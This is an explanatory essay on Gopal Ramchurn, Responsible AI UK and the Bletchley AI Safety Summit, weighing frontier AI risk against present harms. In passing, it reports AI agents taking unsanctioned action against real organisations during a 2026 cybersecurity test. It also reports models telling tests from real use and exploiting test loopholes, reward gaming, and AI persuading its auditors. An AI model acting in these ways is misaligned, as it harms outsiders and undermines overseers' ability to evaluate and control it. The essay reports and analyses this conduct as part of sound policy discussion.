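# Gopal Ramchurn on frontier AI risk and the present harms of AI

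## Gopal Ramchurn, Responsible AI UK and the Bletchley summit

Sarvapali (Gopal) Ramchurn is Professor of Artificial Intelligence at the University of Southampton and chief executive of Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), a research programme paid for by the British government's science funding agency, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). Since 2023 he has taken part, mostly through short statements and joint papers, in an argument over which dangers of AI deserve attention first. Some researchers and governments worry most about catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes harm on a very large scale because someone misuses it or people lose control of it. At the extreme, this includes human extinction, or existential risk. Others point to present harms, the damage AI systems already do when they make biased or unaccountable decisions, spread false information or erode privacy. The argument reached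 its height in Britain in the autumn of 2023, when the government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre north of London.

### From multi-agent systems to Responsible AI UK

Ramchurn's own research is on multi-agent systems, in which many programs or robots pursue their own goals and must coordinate, and on teams of people and agents. Responsible AI UK's first annual report, *Vision to Reality* (2024), gives energy systems and disaster management as examples of his applied work. Before RAi UK, he directed the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub, which was at the centre of a £33 million UKRI programme, according to the AI Standards Hub's short biography, *Sarvapali (Gopal) Ramchurn*. Some of his colleagues there, including Joel Fischer and Kate Devlin, also took posts in RAi UK.

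The University of Southampton announced the programme on 14 June 2023. The university's *UK plans to become AI powerhouse with £31million investment* (2023) named Ramchurn as principal investigator and reported a UKRI award of £31 million. It also quoted his remark that AI "won't threaten humanity", which became his best-known sentence on the subject. The other universities in the team were Queen's University Belfast, Swansea, Glasgow, University College London, Nottingham, King's College London and Cambridge.

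In its first months, Responsible AI UK held town halls in London, Belfast, Glasgow and Cardiff and used them, with a series of roundtables, to decide what research to fund. By early December, according to the University of Southampton's *How are Responsible AI UK connecting the AI ecosystem* (2023), it had committed £1.8 million to seven projects that put existing research to use, and £300,000 to international partnerships. Larger grants, called Keystone Projects, followed in May 2024. Each was worth up to £3.5 million over a maximum of four years.

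*Vision to Reality* reported that UKRI's investment had grown to £35 million, with more than £17 million already in projects, and listed 23 research projects. Responsible AI UK's *RAi UK Annual Report* (2025) listed 157 publications and 36 instances of influence on policy by August 2025. These are the programme's own figures, and the number of instances of influence shows little about what any policymaker did differently.

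### Who met at Bletchley, and about what

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government limited it to around 100 participants, according to *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction it published beforehand. The government's list of confirmed attendees included the United States and China, seven multilateral bodies, 46 organisations from academia and civil society, and about forty companies and industry groups, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Tencent.

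RAi UK is on that list, but the University of Southampton is not, and no individuals are named. No available source says that Ramchurn attended, so we can safely say only that his programme had a place at the summit. He did speak at Bletchley Park five months later, on 16 April 2024, but at an unrelated event held by the industry association Techworks.

The government built the agenda around what it called frontier AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. As the technology improved, a model that qualified in November 2023 would not qualify for long. The agenda also allowed for some narrow systems, built for a single task or a small set of them, if their capabilities were dangerous enough. The term was never settled, and the government acknowledged in November 2023 that it was contested.

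The organisers singled out two kinds of danger within this field. One was misuse, such as using a model to prepare a biological or cyber attack. The other was loss of control over advanced systems meant to follow human intentions. The organisers wrote that they did not wish to minimise misinformation, bias, discrimination or mass automation, but thought existing international processes and each country's domestic policy could deal with these better. In Britain, that domestic policy was chiefly the work announced in the government's white paper on AI regulation.

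The programme for the first morning was somewhat wider than this. As the UK government laid it out, delegates split into four roundtables on risk:

- misuse of frontier AI, including threats to biosecurity and cybersecurity;
- unpredictable advances, meaning sudden leaps in capability as developers scale up their models;
- loss of control, meaning whether very advanced AI could escape human oversight;
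- the integration of frontier AI into society, including election disruption, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality.

The UK government published the chairs' conclusions in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) as the summit's host, not as a statement of its own policy. The misuse group judged that GPT-4 and comparable models made attacks "slightly easier" for less sophisticated actors and expected the danger to grow. The group on unpredictable advances warned that nobody can recall an openly released model that turns out to be dangerous. Participants in the loss-of-control session found the systems of 2023 relatively easy to control because they needed human prompting and generally failed at planning over time, but expected later models to need less prompting and plan better. The fourth group, chaired by Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, used the language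 of the catastrophic-risk debate to describe the societal risks of known frontier AI, calling them "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality".

Present harms therefore had a place at Bletchley, though a smaller one than those most concerned about them wanted. Michelle Donelan, then Technology Secretary, told delegates in her opening speech, *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*, that some of the risks on the agenda were already harming people, while the existence of others was "more contentious and polarizing".

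### The Declaration and the new institute

On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed a joint statement, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). New Zealand added its name in October 2024. The signatories treated the two kinds of risk differently. They saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" in frontier AI and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Their agenda for cooperation was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop policies in each country to match. They also promised to support an international research network and assigned a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety to the companies that develop the most powerful systems.

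The Bletchley Declaration discusses fairness, accountability, bias, privacy and human rights before it turns to frontier AI. The signatories called these issues "critically important" and affirmed the urgency of addressing them, but their response was to welcome work under way in other forums. Their plans for further joint action appear in the paragraphs on frontier AI. The Declaration contains no binding obligations on either subject.

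Britain also used the week to set up a permanent body. It had created a Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) announced that the taskforce's research team would become the core of a new AI Safety Institute, with the same chair, the entrepreneur Ian Hogarth. (The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.) The institute was to test advanced models, do its own research and share information, but it would not regulate AI or certify any system as safe. Its founders listed four areas for early testing: capabilities that criminals or weapon-makers could exploit, effects on society, the strength of a system's safeguards, and loss of control. For the second area, which covered biased outputs, privacy and manipulation, they planned to build on work elsewhere in Britain, including RAi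 UK. On paper, Ramchurn's programme and the institute were complementary.

### The AI Fringe

The AI Fringe, a series of events held in London and around the country from 30 October to 3 November 2023, covered much of what the summit left out. The communications firm Milltown Partners organised it with partners from industry, universities and civil society. It was formally separate from the summit and aimed to include more people and discuss more than frontier safety. The government was friendly to it, and Donelan thanked the organisers in *Secretary of State speech to AI fringe*, delivered on the opening day.

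RAi UK was a founding partner, and Ramchurn certainly took part. Gina Neff, who led RAi UK's strategy group, wrote in *AI Safety Summit Diary* (2023) that she watched him on a panel at the British Library on the afternoon of 30 October. Martha Lane Fox, the internet entrepreneur and peer, hosted the panel, which discussed what RAi UK had heard at its consultations around the UK. Neff came away worried that conversations about responsible AI could ignore the concerns of regional economies. In its listing for the session, *Responsible AI Research* (2023), Responsible AI UK had promised to contrast those findings with the summit's outputs, although the summit did not open until two days after the panel.

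Early in 2024 the partners published a paper, *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*. RAi UK worked with the Alan Turing Institute on the academic chapter, which covers skills, AI in use, and regulation.

### The disagreement of 2023

Hardly anyone in this dispute denied that present harms exist. People disagreed about what should come first, and about whether focusing on one kind of danger drew attention away from the other.

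The organisers made catastrophic risk the summit's priority. They argued that even the builders of the next models could not reliably predict what those models would do, that misuse could kill people, and that governments urgently needed to discuss this internationally. They also argued that other harms already had their own forums. The strength of this case for a division of labour depends on whether those forums adequately addressed the other harms.

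Trade unions and civil society groups mostly took the opposite view. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one*, they called the event a "missed opportunity", partly because it favoured speculative future risks over harms already happening, and partly because it excluded workers and gave big technology companies too large a role. Wendy Hall, a Southampton computer scientist who chairs RAi UK's council of ambassadors, and Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, made a related argument in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023). They thought the influence of American technology companies had helped push the debate towards existential risk after the release of ChatGPT, and away from misinformation, copyright and threats to elections. They added that 27 countries may find it easier to agree on distant, vague risks than on their existing disputes.

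Many people thought present harms and frontier risks should be addressed together. Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with members from industry and civil society, chaired the roundtable on national policy, which concluded that governments should address existing as well as emerging risks. The Partnership's account of the week, *UK AI Safety Summit*, carried the heading "Safety for Society Today and Tomorrow". Neff had written a week before the summit that AI safety "isn't just a challenge for the future".

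Hall, too, ended up closer to this position than the article with Ray might suggest. In *After the Summit*, Hall and the policy consultant Ben Hawes found it reasonable to say that known harms belonged at the core of the agenda, and to suspect that the companies had helped to keep them out (Hawes and Hall, 2023). But they also considered international work on long-term risk a real gain that no other forum seemed about to deliver, and doubted that this work had held back cooperation on more immediate problems. Their condition was that it should not take money or political attention from those problems.

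### What Ramchurn has put on record

Ramchurn has published no long statement of his position in this debate, and some of the available evidence is more reliable than the rest. The most reliable sources are two quotations that his university released in 2023. In June he dismissed the idea of a threat to humanity, and in December he spoke of the need to "quickly address the harms engendered by current and future AI systems". Both are his own words, but they come from press notices meant to promote the programme and include no supporting argument. His signed forewords to the annual reports are similar. In the second he wrote that RAi UK would "focus on greater present impacts while anticipating future threats and challenges".

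Ramchurn's slides from the Techworks event, *Connecting UK Research to Responsible AI* (2024), come closest to a direct comment on the summit. One slide says that the government had recently highlighted longer-term safety issues, and adds that "short to medium term risks remain outstanding". He presented the slides under his own name, so it is fair to say that he endorsed this line. But the wording may well be collective, because the line is part of a description of one of RAi UK's three research themes, which came out of the programme's consultations.

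Ramchurn's contribution to the joint submissions is harder to make out. *Responsible AI Governance* (Kiden, Stahl and colleagues, 2024) responds to the United Nations' interim report on governing AI. Its suggested citation lists 25 authors, with Ramchurn 23rd, but RAi UK's second annual report credits only three people, including him. He is listed first of 13 authors on a response about copyright, and seventh of eight on one about human rights, for which Sarah Kiden gave the oral evidence to Parliament. Signing such papers shows only broad agreement with them. The academic chapter of the AI Fringe paper is even weaker evidence, because its editors state that the views in it belong to no particular person or organisation.

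He also served as a Senior Adviser to the International AI Safety Report, with a focus on sustainability, but the report's conclusions are not necessarily his. The most recent item is a post of 11 September 2026 about the AI company Anthropic and the AI Security Institute. Responsible AI UK lists Aled Lloyd Owen as lead author, with "contributions" from Neff, Ramchurn and Hall. The byline does not show who wrote which parts.

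## Whether AI threatens humanity

Ramchurn made his boldest recorded claim in June 2023: "We don't need to fear artificial intelligence, it won't threaten humanity". It appeared in the University of Southampton's announcement of the £31 million grant, where he offered no argument for it. Two weeks earlier, well-known AI researchers had signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ramchurn may have been answering them, though he did not mention the statement.

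### What he could have meant

We can read the remark in three ways. Ramchurn might have meant that AI cannot cause a catastrophe. He might have meant that it will not cause one if people build and govern it well. Or he might mainly have been telling the public that alarm is the wrong response, whatever the size of the risk. The differences matter because evidence against one of these claims may not count against another.

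Other academics have argued for each position more openly. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, came close to the flat denial in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*. "There is no existential threat or any evidence for one", Sharkey wrote, and pointed instead to inaccurate and prejudiced systems in policing, justice and job interviews. Aaron Snoswell, one of five experts asked by The Conversation, took the conditional view, arguing that all AI risks ultimately come from human choices and that the remedy is better leaders, institutions and governance. Three of the five answered that AI poses no existential risk (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, *Does AI pose an existential risk?*). Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI, made the complaint about fear in *How Could AI Drive Humanity Extinct?* Cristianini favoured reducing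 the risk but thought the wording of the 22-word statement was bound to create alarm, and asked its authors to be more specific.

In the rest of the June statement, Ramchurn said that AI should be technically safe and accountable, and that people would need to understand its effects on users' wellbeing and rights, and on wider society, before they could trust it. Someone who thought AI harmless would be unlikely to list such requirements. But he listed them as conditions for public trust and did not say that humanity's safety depends on them, and "won't" is an unqualified prediction. A reader can reasonably and charitably infer the conditional claim, but only by joining two thoughts that Ramchurn left separate.

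The second statement, from August 2023, is milder. In the University of Southampton's *Southampton at heart of UK’s plans to become AI powerhouse* (2023), Ramchurn said that AI "does not need to be feared". He thought it could be trustworthy in the way it functions, but that the public did not trust it yet, "maybe" because it used personal data in ways people would not want. He added that it needed to be technically safe and to benefit everyone. He did not repeat the claim about humanity; he was talking about public attitudes, and his example was privacy. Together, the two statements best support the reading about fear. They give some support to the conditional reading and very little to the idea that AI cannot cause a catastrophe.

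No later statement by Ramchurn about extinction has come to light, so he is not known to have withdrawn or defended his 2023 prediction. *Meet the Academic building trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a profile published by Connected Places Catapult, describes him as an "AI optimist" who has concerns about where the technology is heading. His December 2023 remark about harms from current and future systems does not specify how large the future harms might be. The September 2026 post to which he contributed is about who gets to assess frontier models.

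### His role in the International AI Safety Report

Ramchurn's name appears in the International AI Safety Report, a major official assessment of catastrophic risk initiated by the governments at Bletchley. It began as a "State of the Science" report, which Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit* (2024) described as one of the new AI Safety Institute's first tasks. The institute was to host a group of expert writers under Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Bengio chaired both, and the institute still provides part of the secretariat.

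The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists Ramchurn among 24 senior advisers. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the first edition, had already named him as a senior adviser in November 2025. Senior advisers comment on a consolidated draft, as do reviewers from industry and civil society and a panel of experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The writers use the comments "where appropriate" and have full discretion over the text. According to a disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of any individual in the writing or advisory groups.

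The list of advisers is a good reason to take that disclaimer seriously. It includes Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, who thinks nobody knows how to keep a superintelligent system under control, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who has argued that AI is a "normal technology". They cannot both agree with every judgement in the report, and the list doesn't show where Ramchurn stands.

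Bengio and colleagues defined loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. They judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. They also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so developers could miss a dangerous capability before release. The analysis drew on evidence published before December 2025, which, for risks that depend on future capabilities, consisted of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. These findings do not support the claim that AI cannot cause a catastrophe. They suggest only that current systems cannot yet cause one through loss of control, and the finding about tests makes even that less certain.

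The contributors acknowledged that they disagreed on some points, and they did not try to settle the largest uncertainties. They thought progress up to 2030 might slow, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems began to speed up AI research. They also noted that economists disagree about whether new jobs will make up for those that AI removes. Bengio and colleagues wrote that this uncertainty leaves governments with an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

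The 2026 edition gave less room to present harms than the 2025 edition, which had covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. It concentrated on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and left the broader concerns to other assessments, including that of a United Nations scientific panel. It still included harms already occurring, such as scams, blackmail, non-consensual intimate imagery and criminals' use of AI in cyberattacks. But the narrower scope left out several subjects on which Ramchurn's programme works. Nothing public shows whether he objected to the change or thought it a sensible division of labour.

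### What AI researchers worry about

Evidence on Responsible AI UK's website seems, at first, to support the 2023 remark. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, which Responsible AI UK published on 11 December 2025, Ananya Karanam answered the title's question with "Our survey suggests not". Karanam was part of a team at University College London. Ramchurn was not an author of the post or the study behind it.

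Three months later, the team reported the study in full in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). In June and July 2024, they had emailed 99,516 people chosen at random from the 165,226 who had posted AI papers on a popular preprint site since January 2020. Of those emailed, 7,595 started the questionnaire and 5,318 finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 responses from people in 92 countries. The response rate they give, 7.6%, matches the number who started. The rate for those who finished is 5.3%. Over three quarters of the sample worked in universities or research organisations.

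One item asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Respondents answered in their own words, and the team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories for each answer. No single worry dominated:

| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
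| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Karanam and the full study both emphasise the 3% figure for existential risk. That figure depends a good deal on how the coders divided the categories. They put worries about whether AI will follow human values, about superintelligence and about humans losing their agency into separate categories. Since one answer could fall into several categories, the share of people with any of these concerns must lie between 4% and about 10%. The most common worry, malicious use, overlaps with what the Bletchley organisers counted as frontier risk. Karanam noted that few of the respondents who raised it described a specific use, so some may have had biological weapons in mind and others petty fraud.

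The wording matters even more, because a person's greatest worry may not reflect how probable they think a disaster is. A researcher who thinks there is a one in ten chance of human extinction might still name misinformation, because it is happening now. An earlier survey by AI Impacts, in 2023, asked 2,778 AI researchers directly for the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. O'Donovan and colleagues objected that this treated researchers as forecasters and hid their uncertainty. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that other researchers criticised the framing of the questions and AI Impacts' funding from groups close to effective altruism, a movement known for its gloomy view of advanced AI. Asking for the probability of extinction puts extinction in people's minds, while asking for one top worry misses any risk that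 many people take seriously but few put first.

The UCL survey is good evidence that researchers' worries were varied and mostly concerned how people use AI. It also found that 87% thought the benefits at least balanced the risks, which gives some support to the view that the public need not take its mood from the most alarming voices. The survey cannot establish whether AI could cause a catastrophe, because even a large majority would only show what researchers believed. Karanam herself wrote that the value of the answers did not lie in "their predictive power". The survey is also limited by its date, the summer of 2024, and because people who answer such surveys are partly self-selected, as O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledged.

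### Later warnings and replies

AI systems have changed a lot since then. In August 2026 the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents in a routine cybersecurity test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026), and the institute saw "a shift in the risk landscape". The incident was nowhere near a catastrophe, but it shows that capable agents can act against outsiders without anyone instructing them to, which is part of the loss-of-control argument.

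Capabilities were also growing quickly. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. They also reported that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Neither the programming ability nor the inconclusive testing shows that the models are dangerous. But capabilities are changing so quickly that it is risky to rely on what systems cannot do in any given year. The speed also matters if Ramchurn's remark is read as conditional, because it leaves regulators and safety researchers less time to make the condition true.

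In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned, citing deep concern that AI could wipe out humanity. *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) reports that Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans at 10%. That estimate is not based on a record of past cases, so it is best taken as a measure of how worried one well-informed person is. News also emerged that week that the AI Security Institute had not received early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, although some vetted American organisations had, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. If safety depends on good governance, the loss of an outside check is a reason for concern.

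The reasoning behind such fears is older than these events. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, has warned for years that AI systems could take over. One of his concerns is that developers reward models for scoring well, which is not quite the same as rewarding them for helping people, so a capable model may learn to game the grading. Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, has said he now expects superintelligence much sooner than he once did. Neither can show that a takeover will happen, and expert warnings have been wrong before. But Christiano describes a specific way for things to go wrong, and Bengio and colleagues had documented an early sign of it in February, when they reported that models tend to exploit loopholes in tests. This makes an unqualified "it won't threaten humanity" much harder to defend than it was in June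 2023.

The most substantial case on the other side is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both of whom contributed to the 2026 International AI Safety Report. They compared AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society because people and organisations are slow to change how they work. They expected AI's effects to arrive at a similar pace, and thought that people could remain in control of it. The speed of adoption weakens this argument somewhat. Bengio and colleagues reported that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and found that AI had spread faster than the personal computer. Still, using a chatbot every week is a much smaller change than reorganising a company around it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommended resilience, meaning a society better able to withstand accidents and misuse. This is close to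 the conditional reading of Ramchurn, that people can manage the danger only if they work at it.

In *AI's existential crisis*, Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter (2026), of the Oxford Internet Institute, considered the public's response instead. They argued that a promise of growth is not enough from companies that call their own products an existential risk. These companies depend on the public, which is therefore entitled to ask more of them. One can accept this argument whether the companies are right about the risk or exaggerating it. It also suggests that the public can make demands of the companies rather than respond with fear or accept reassurance.

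Many people in Britain are nonetheless afraid of AI. In *Why AI will fail without the humanities and social sciences*, Hetan Shah (2026), chief executive of the British Academy, cited King's College London research which found that 41% of people fear AI and only 24% think it positive for humanity. These figures do not show whether the fear is justified, but the reasons for it seem to have changed. In August 2023, Ramchurn tentatively attributed public distrust to the use of personal data. Three years later, Shah pointed to AI agents that had hacked into other companies.

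## Whether the focus on frontier AI left present harms unattended

Ramchurn said little about the size of the danger from AI after the summer of 2023. His later remarks are mostly about work that still needs doing, and they fit a complaint that many people made around the time of the summit: the British government was so taken up with frontier AI that it neglected present harms. He never set this out as an argument. Reconstructed from his remarks and from those of people who made the complaint more fully, it runs like this:

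1. AI systems already in use harm people, and existing law protects those people badly.
2. The government built the Bletchley summit and its new institute around frontier models.
3. Attention and money are limited, so work on frontier models comes at the expense of work on present harms.
4. The government should therefore shift its effort towards present harms.

### What Ramchurn said and left unsaid

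In slides from April 2024, Ramchurn wrote that people who deal with automated systems in digital public services and important private ones have "few established routes to control, transparency and redress". On another slide, with pictures of facial recognition, predictive policing, warehouse robots and autonomous vehicles, he warned technologists about systems that fail "with no explanation and no measures of recourse". He also listed privacy, bias, accessibility, labour rights, social justice and sustainability as areas where the damage from AI may outweigh the benefit.

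He was more guarded about the government's priorities. His slides contrast longer-term safety with nearer risks that "remain outstanding", and the contrast looks deliberate, but "outstanding" means only that the work is unfinished. Ramchurn did not write that long-term work had caused the delay, and he is not known to have claimed that one kind of work takes money or attention from the other. The case for shifting effort away from frontier AI depends on that claim, because otherwise a government could do more about present harms and leave its frontier programme as it is.

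Ramchurn did not ask for a shift in his remark of December 2023 either. He wanted to keep up the momentum of the AI Fringe, and he called for quick action on the harms of both current and future systems. The University of Southampton notice that quoted him opens with the Bletchley Declaration and presents RAi UK's work as the kind of cooperation the Declaration called for, so he was probably not protesting against the summit.

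He seems to have made no other public comment on the summit at the time. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the UK AI Safety Summit* has responses from eight experts, but not from him, and no press interview with him about the summit from that autumn has come to light. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies the effects of AI on society, came much closer to the full argument in that round-up. Birtwistle wanted governments to hold companies to "mitigating all AI harms – not just those at the frontier", and thought that more than a decade of research on those harms already justified regulation.

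### Protection from present harms

The summit's organisers had left such harms to existing forums and domestic policy. Nearly three years later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, examined how domestic policy had dealt with them. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), drew on ten sessions of oral evidence and more than 70 written submissions. Witnesses described sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, profiling of prisoners that affected Black and minority ethnic people most, and software that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

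The committee called the law on such systems "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some AI harms, but no single body coordinates their work, so some people who suffer harm will get no redress. AI developers can also pass legal liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, which often have less money and are worse placed to spot the risk. Ramchurn had made a similar point about redress in his slides two years earlier.

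The committee's evidence shows what kinds of harm occur, but much less about how often they occur. It is also not entirely independent of Ramchurn, since his slides list the committee's special adviser, the legal scholar Karen Yeung, as the lead of a project that RAi UK funded. Still, the committee was cross-party, and its conclusion is the best evidence so far that the domestic half of the division of labour proposed at Bletchley did not work as promised.

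### The remit of the summit and the institute

Ministers and officials disputed that they had left these harms out. The Bletchley Declaration names bias, fairness and accountability. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), taken a week later, the chair asked Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, whether unacceptable bias in an AI system was a safety risk, and he answered, "I think it is a safety risk". Clifford rejected the division into long-term and short-term risks because he expected much more powerful models within a year. Emran Mian, the senior official who appeared with him, thought the press had "massively oversold" the opposition between civil society groups worried about the present and companies worried about extinction.

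Clifford also gave an example. The institute's researchers opened each roundtable on risk with a presentation, and in one, on bias, they described their finding that a model gave less ambitious advice when cues in the question suggested that the person asking was working class. Clifford thought it was "semantics" whether to call this a safety question, since most people in the room agreed that developers had to deal with it.

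But he also said that the summit had focused "in particular on catastrophic risk", and the companies' agreement supports this. Nine developers promised to let governments test their next models before release, but only for the most extreme risks, such as those to national security. A demonstration at Bletchley dealt with bias, but the agreement that gave the institute access to new models did not cover it.

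The gap widened in February 2025, when the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Rough (2026) explains in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, that the government had taken "safety" to mean preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether accidental or deliberate. That definition easily covers biased advice. Fortune (2025) reported a statement accompanying the new name that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It also quoted the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, as saying that "the Institute's focus from the start has been on security". His comment is hard to reconcile with the founding plan, which included testing for biased outputs, or with the presentation on social class.

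The AI Security Institute (AISI) has continued to do some research on AI's effects on society. In April 2026 it published work on reducing sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, and in May it announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes research on how society can withstand harm from AI. But its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the institute's testing as covering "domains critical to national security and public safety", which would rarely include discrimination by a recruitment tool or a benefits office.

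The government says such cases are the responsibility of other bodies. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, told Parliament in April 2026 that most AI should be regulated "at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A financial regulator, for instance, would oversee AI in banking. Narayan said the institute's job was to build evidence about risk, and that it had tested over 30 models.

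Critics of the institute have given a sound reason for keeping the two jobs apart. The Ada Lovelace Institute has argued that testing a model on its own cannot show that products built with it are safe to use. A model that refuses to help with a biological weapon may still do harm when a council uses it to identify people suspected of benefit fraud, because the harm depends on the council's data, how staff treat the output, and whether anyone can appeal. Ramchurn made a similar point in his slides, calling for "systems-based approaches, beyond testing of individual AI algorithms". Even a generous reading of the institute's record leaves most present harms to the regulators, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that the regulators leave gaps.

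### Whether one kind of work crowded out the other

None of this establishes that present harms went unattended because the government was focused on frontier models, since the two may only have coincided.

There is little evidence that the focus on frontier AI diverted money from present harms. Mian told MPs that the institute had £100 million for that financial year and the next, and that the government would maintain this level of funding until the end of the decade. RAi UK's original grant was £31 million. The comparison is suggestive, but the sums cover different periods, RAi UK is only one of many bodies that deal with present harms, and nobody has shown that the institute's budget would otherwise have gone to such work. Regulators seem to have been short of money. Computer Weekly reported that in 2024 Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons science committee, worried that they were "under-resourced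 compared to the finance that major developers can command", but he was comparing them with the companies, not the institute.

Attention is harder to measure, and well-informed people disagreed about whether frontier AI had drawn it away from present harms. Early in 2024, a House of Lords committee that examined large language models, the technology behind chatbots, concluded that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to SCL, a society for technology lawyers. The committee still could not rule out catastrophic risks, and it asked for mandatory safety tests of high-risk models.

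Hawes and Hall had doubted the distraction claim a few weeks after the summit. They argued that countries had already begun to cooperate on nearer risks in other organisations, where progress was slow because the issues were tied up with other political disputes, and that research on long-term risks would very likely improve understanding of the whole range. Their first reason concerns cooperation between countries, so it does not show whether ministers in London would have done more about bias at home had they spent less of 2023 preparing for Bletchley. Hawes and Hall had a weaker answer to another criticism, that the summit shut out many human rights organisations.

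In the Science Media Centre round-up, Nicole Wheeler, a microbiologist at the University of Birmingham, agreed that AI was already causing widespread harm and that attempts at redress had fallen short. But she argued that the summit's subjects had themselves been relatively neglected before they suddenly emerged, and that harms on that scale "can't be addressed after they have occurred". A court can, at least in principle, compensate someone whom an algorithm wrongly turned down for a job, but nobody can do the same after an engineered epidemic. This is a good reason to start early on catastrophic risk even if it is improbable, though not a reason to delay on anything else. Wheeler worried that a focus on the "frontier" would make it harder to regulate models already on the market, and might let companies relax restrictions on a capable model as soon as a better one appeared.

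The legislative record is the strongest evidence against the idea that frontier AI drew effort away from present harms. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that, three years after Bletchley, Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. Frontier risks got a summit and an institute, a good deal more than present harms got, but no law. Birtwistle had complained in 2023 that the government kept saying it would not "rush to regulate" AI. That reluctance explains the gaps in both areas better than competition between them does, and moving effort from one to the other would not end it.

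### Persuasion as a hard case

Some risks are not clearly either frontier risks or present harms. The best example is persuasion by AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reported four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, on whether AI can change people's minds better than skilled humans can. Five of the paper's eight authors worked at the institute.

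In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy position on a scale from 0 to 100, talked by text with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral, so that the team could subtract any change not due to persuasion. The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The elite debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

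| Human persuaders | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Coached debaters, with the AI held to human speed and length | 0.0 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for coaching and spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching did not significantly improve their results. The debaters had averaged 54 words a reply and taken about a minute and a half to write each one, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the team held the AI to roughly the human pace and length, it lost its lead and did no better than the coached debaters. In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective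 as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

This can reasonably be called a frontier risk. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI system with aims of its own could use persuasion on the people who audit it, which would be a step towards loss of control. But they also mention scams, disinformation and political campaigns, which are present harms. The models they tested included ChatGPT-4o, which the public had been using for two years. If the advantage comes from producing a lot of information quickly, ordinary commercial chatbots already have it.

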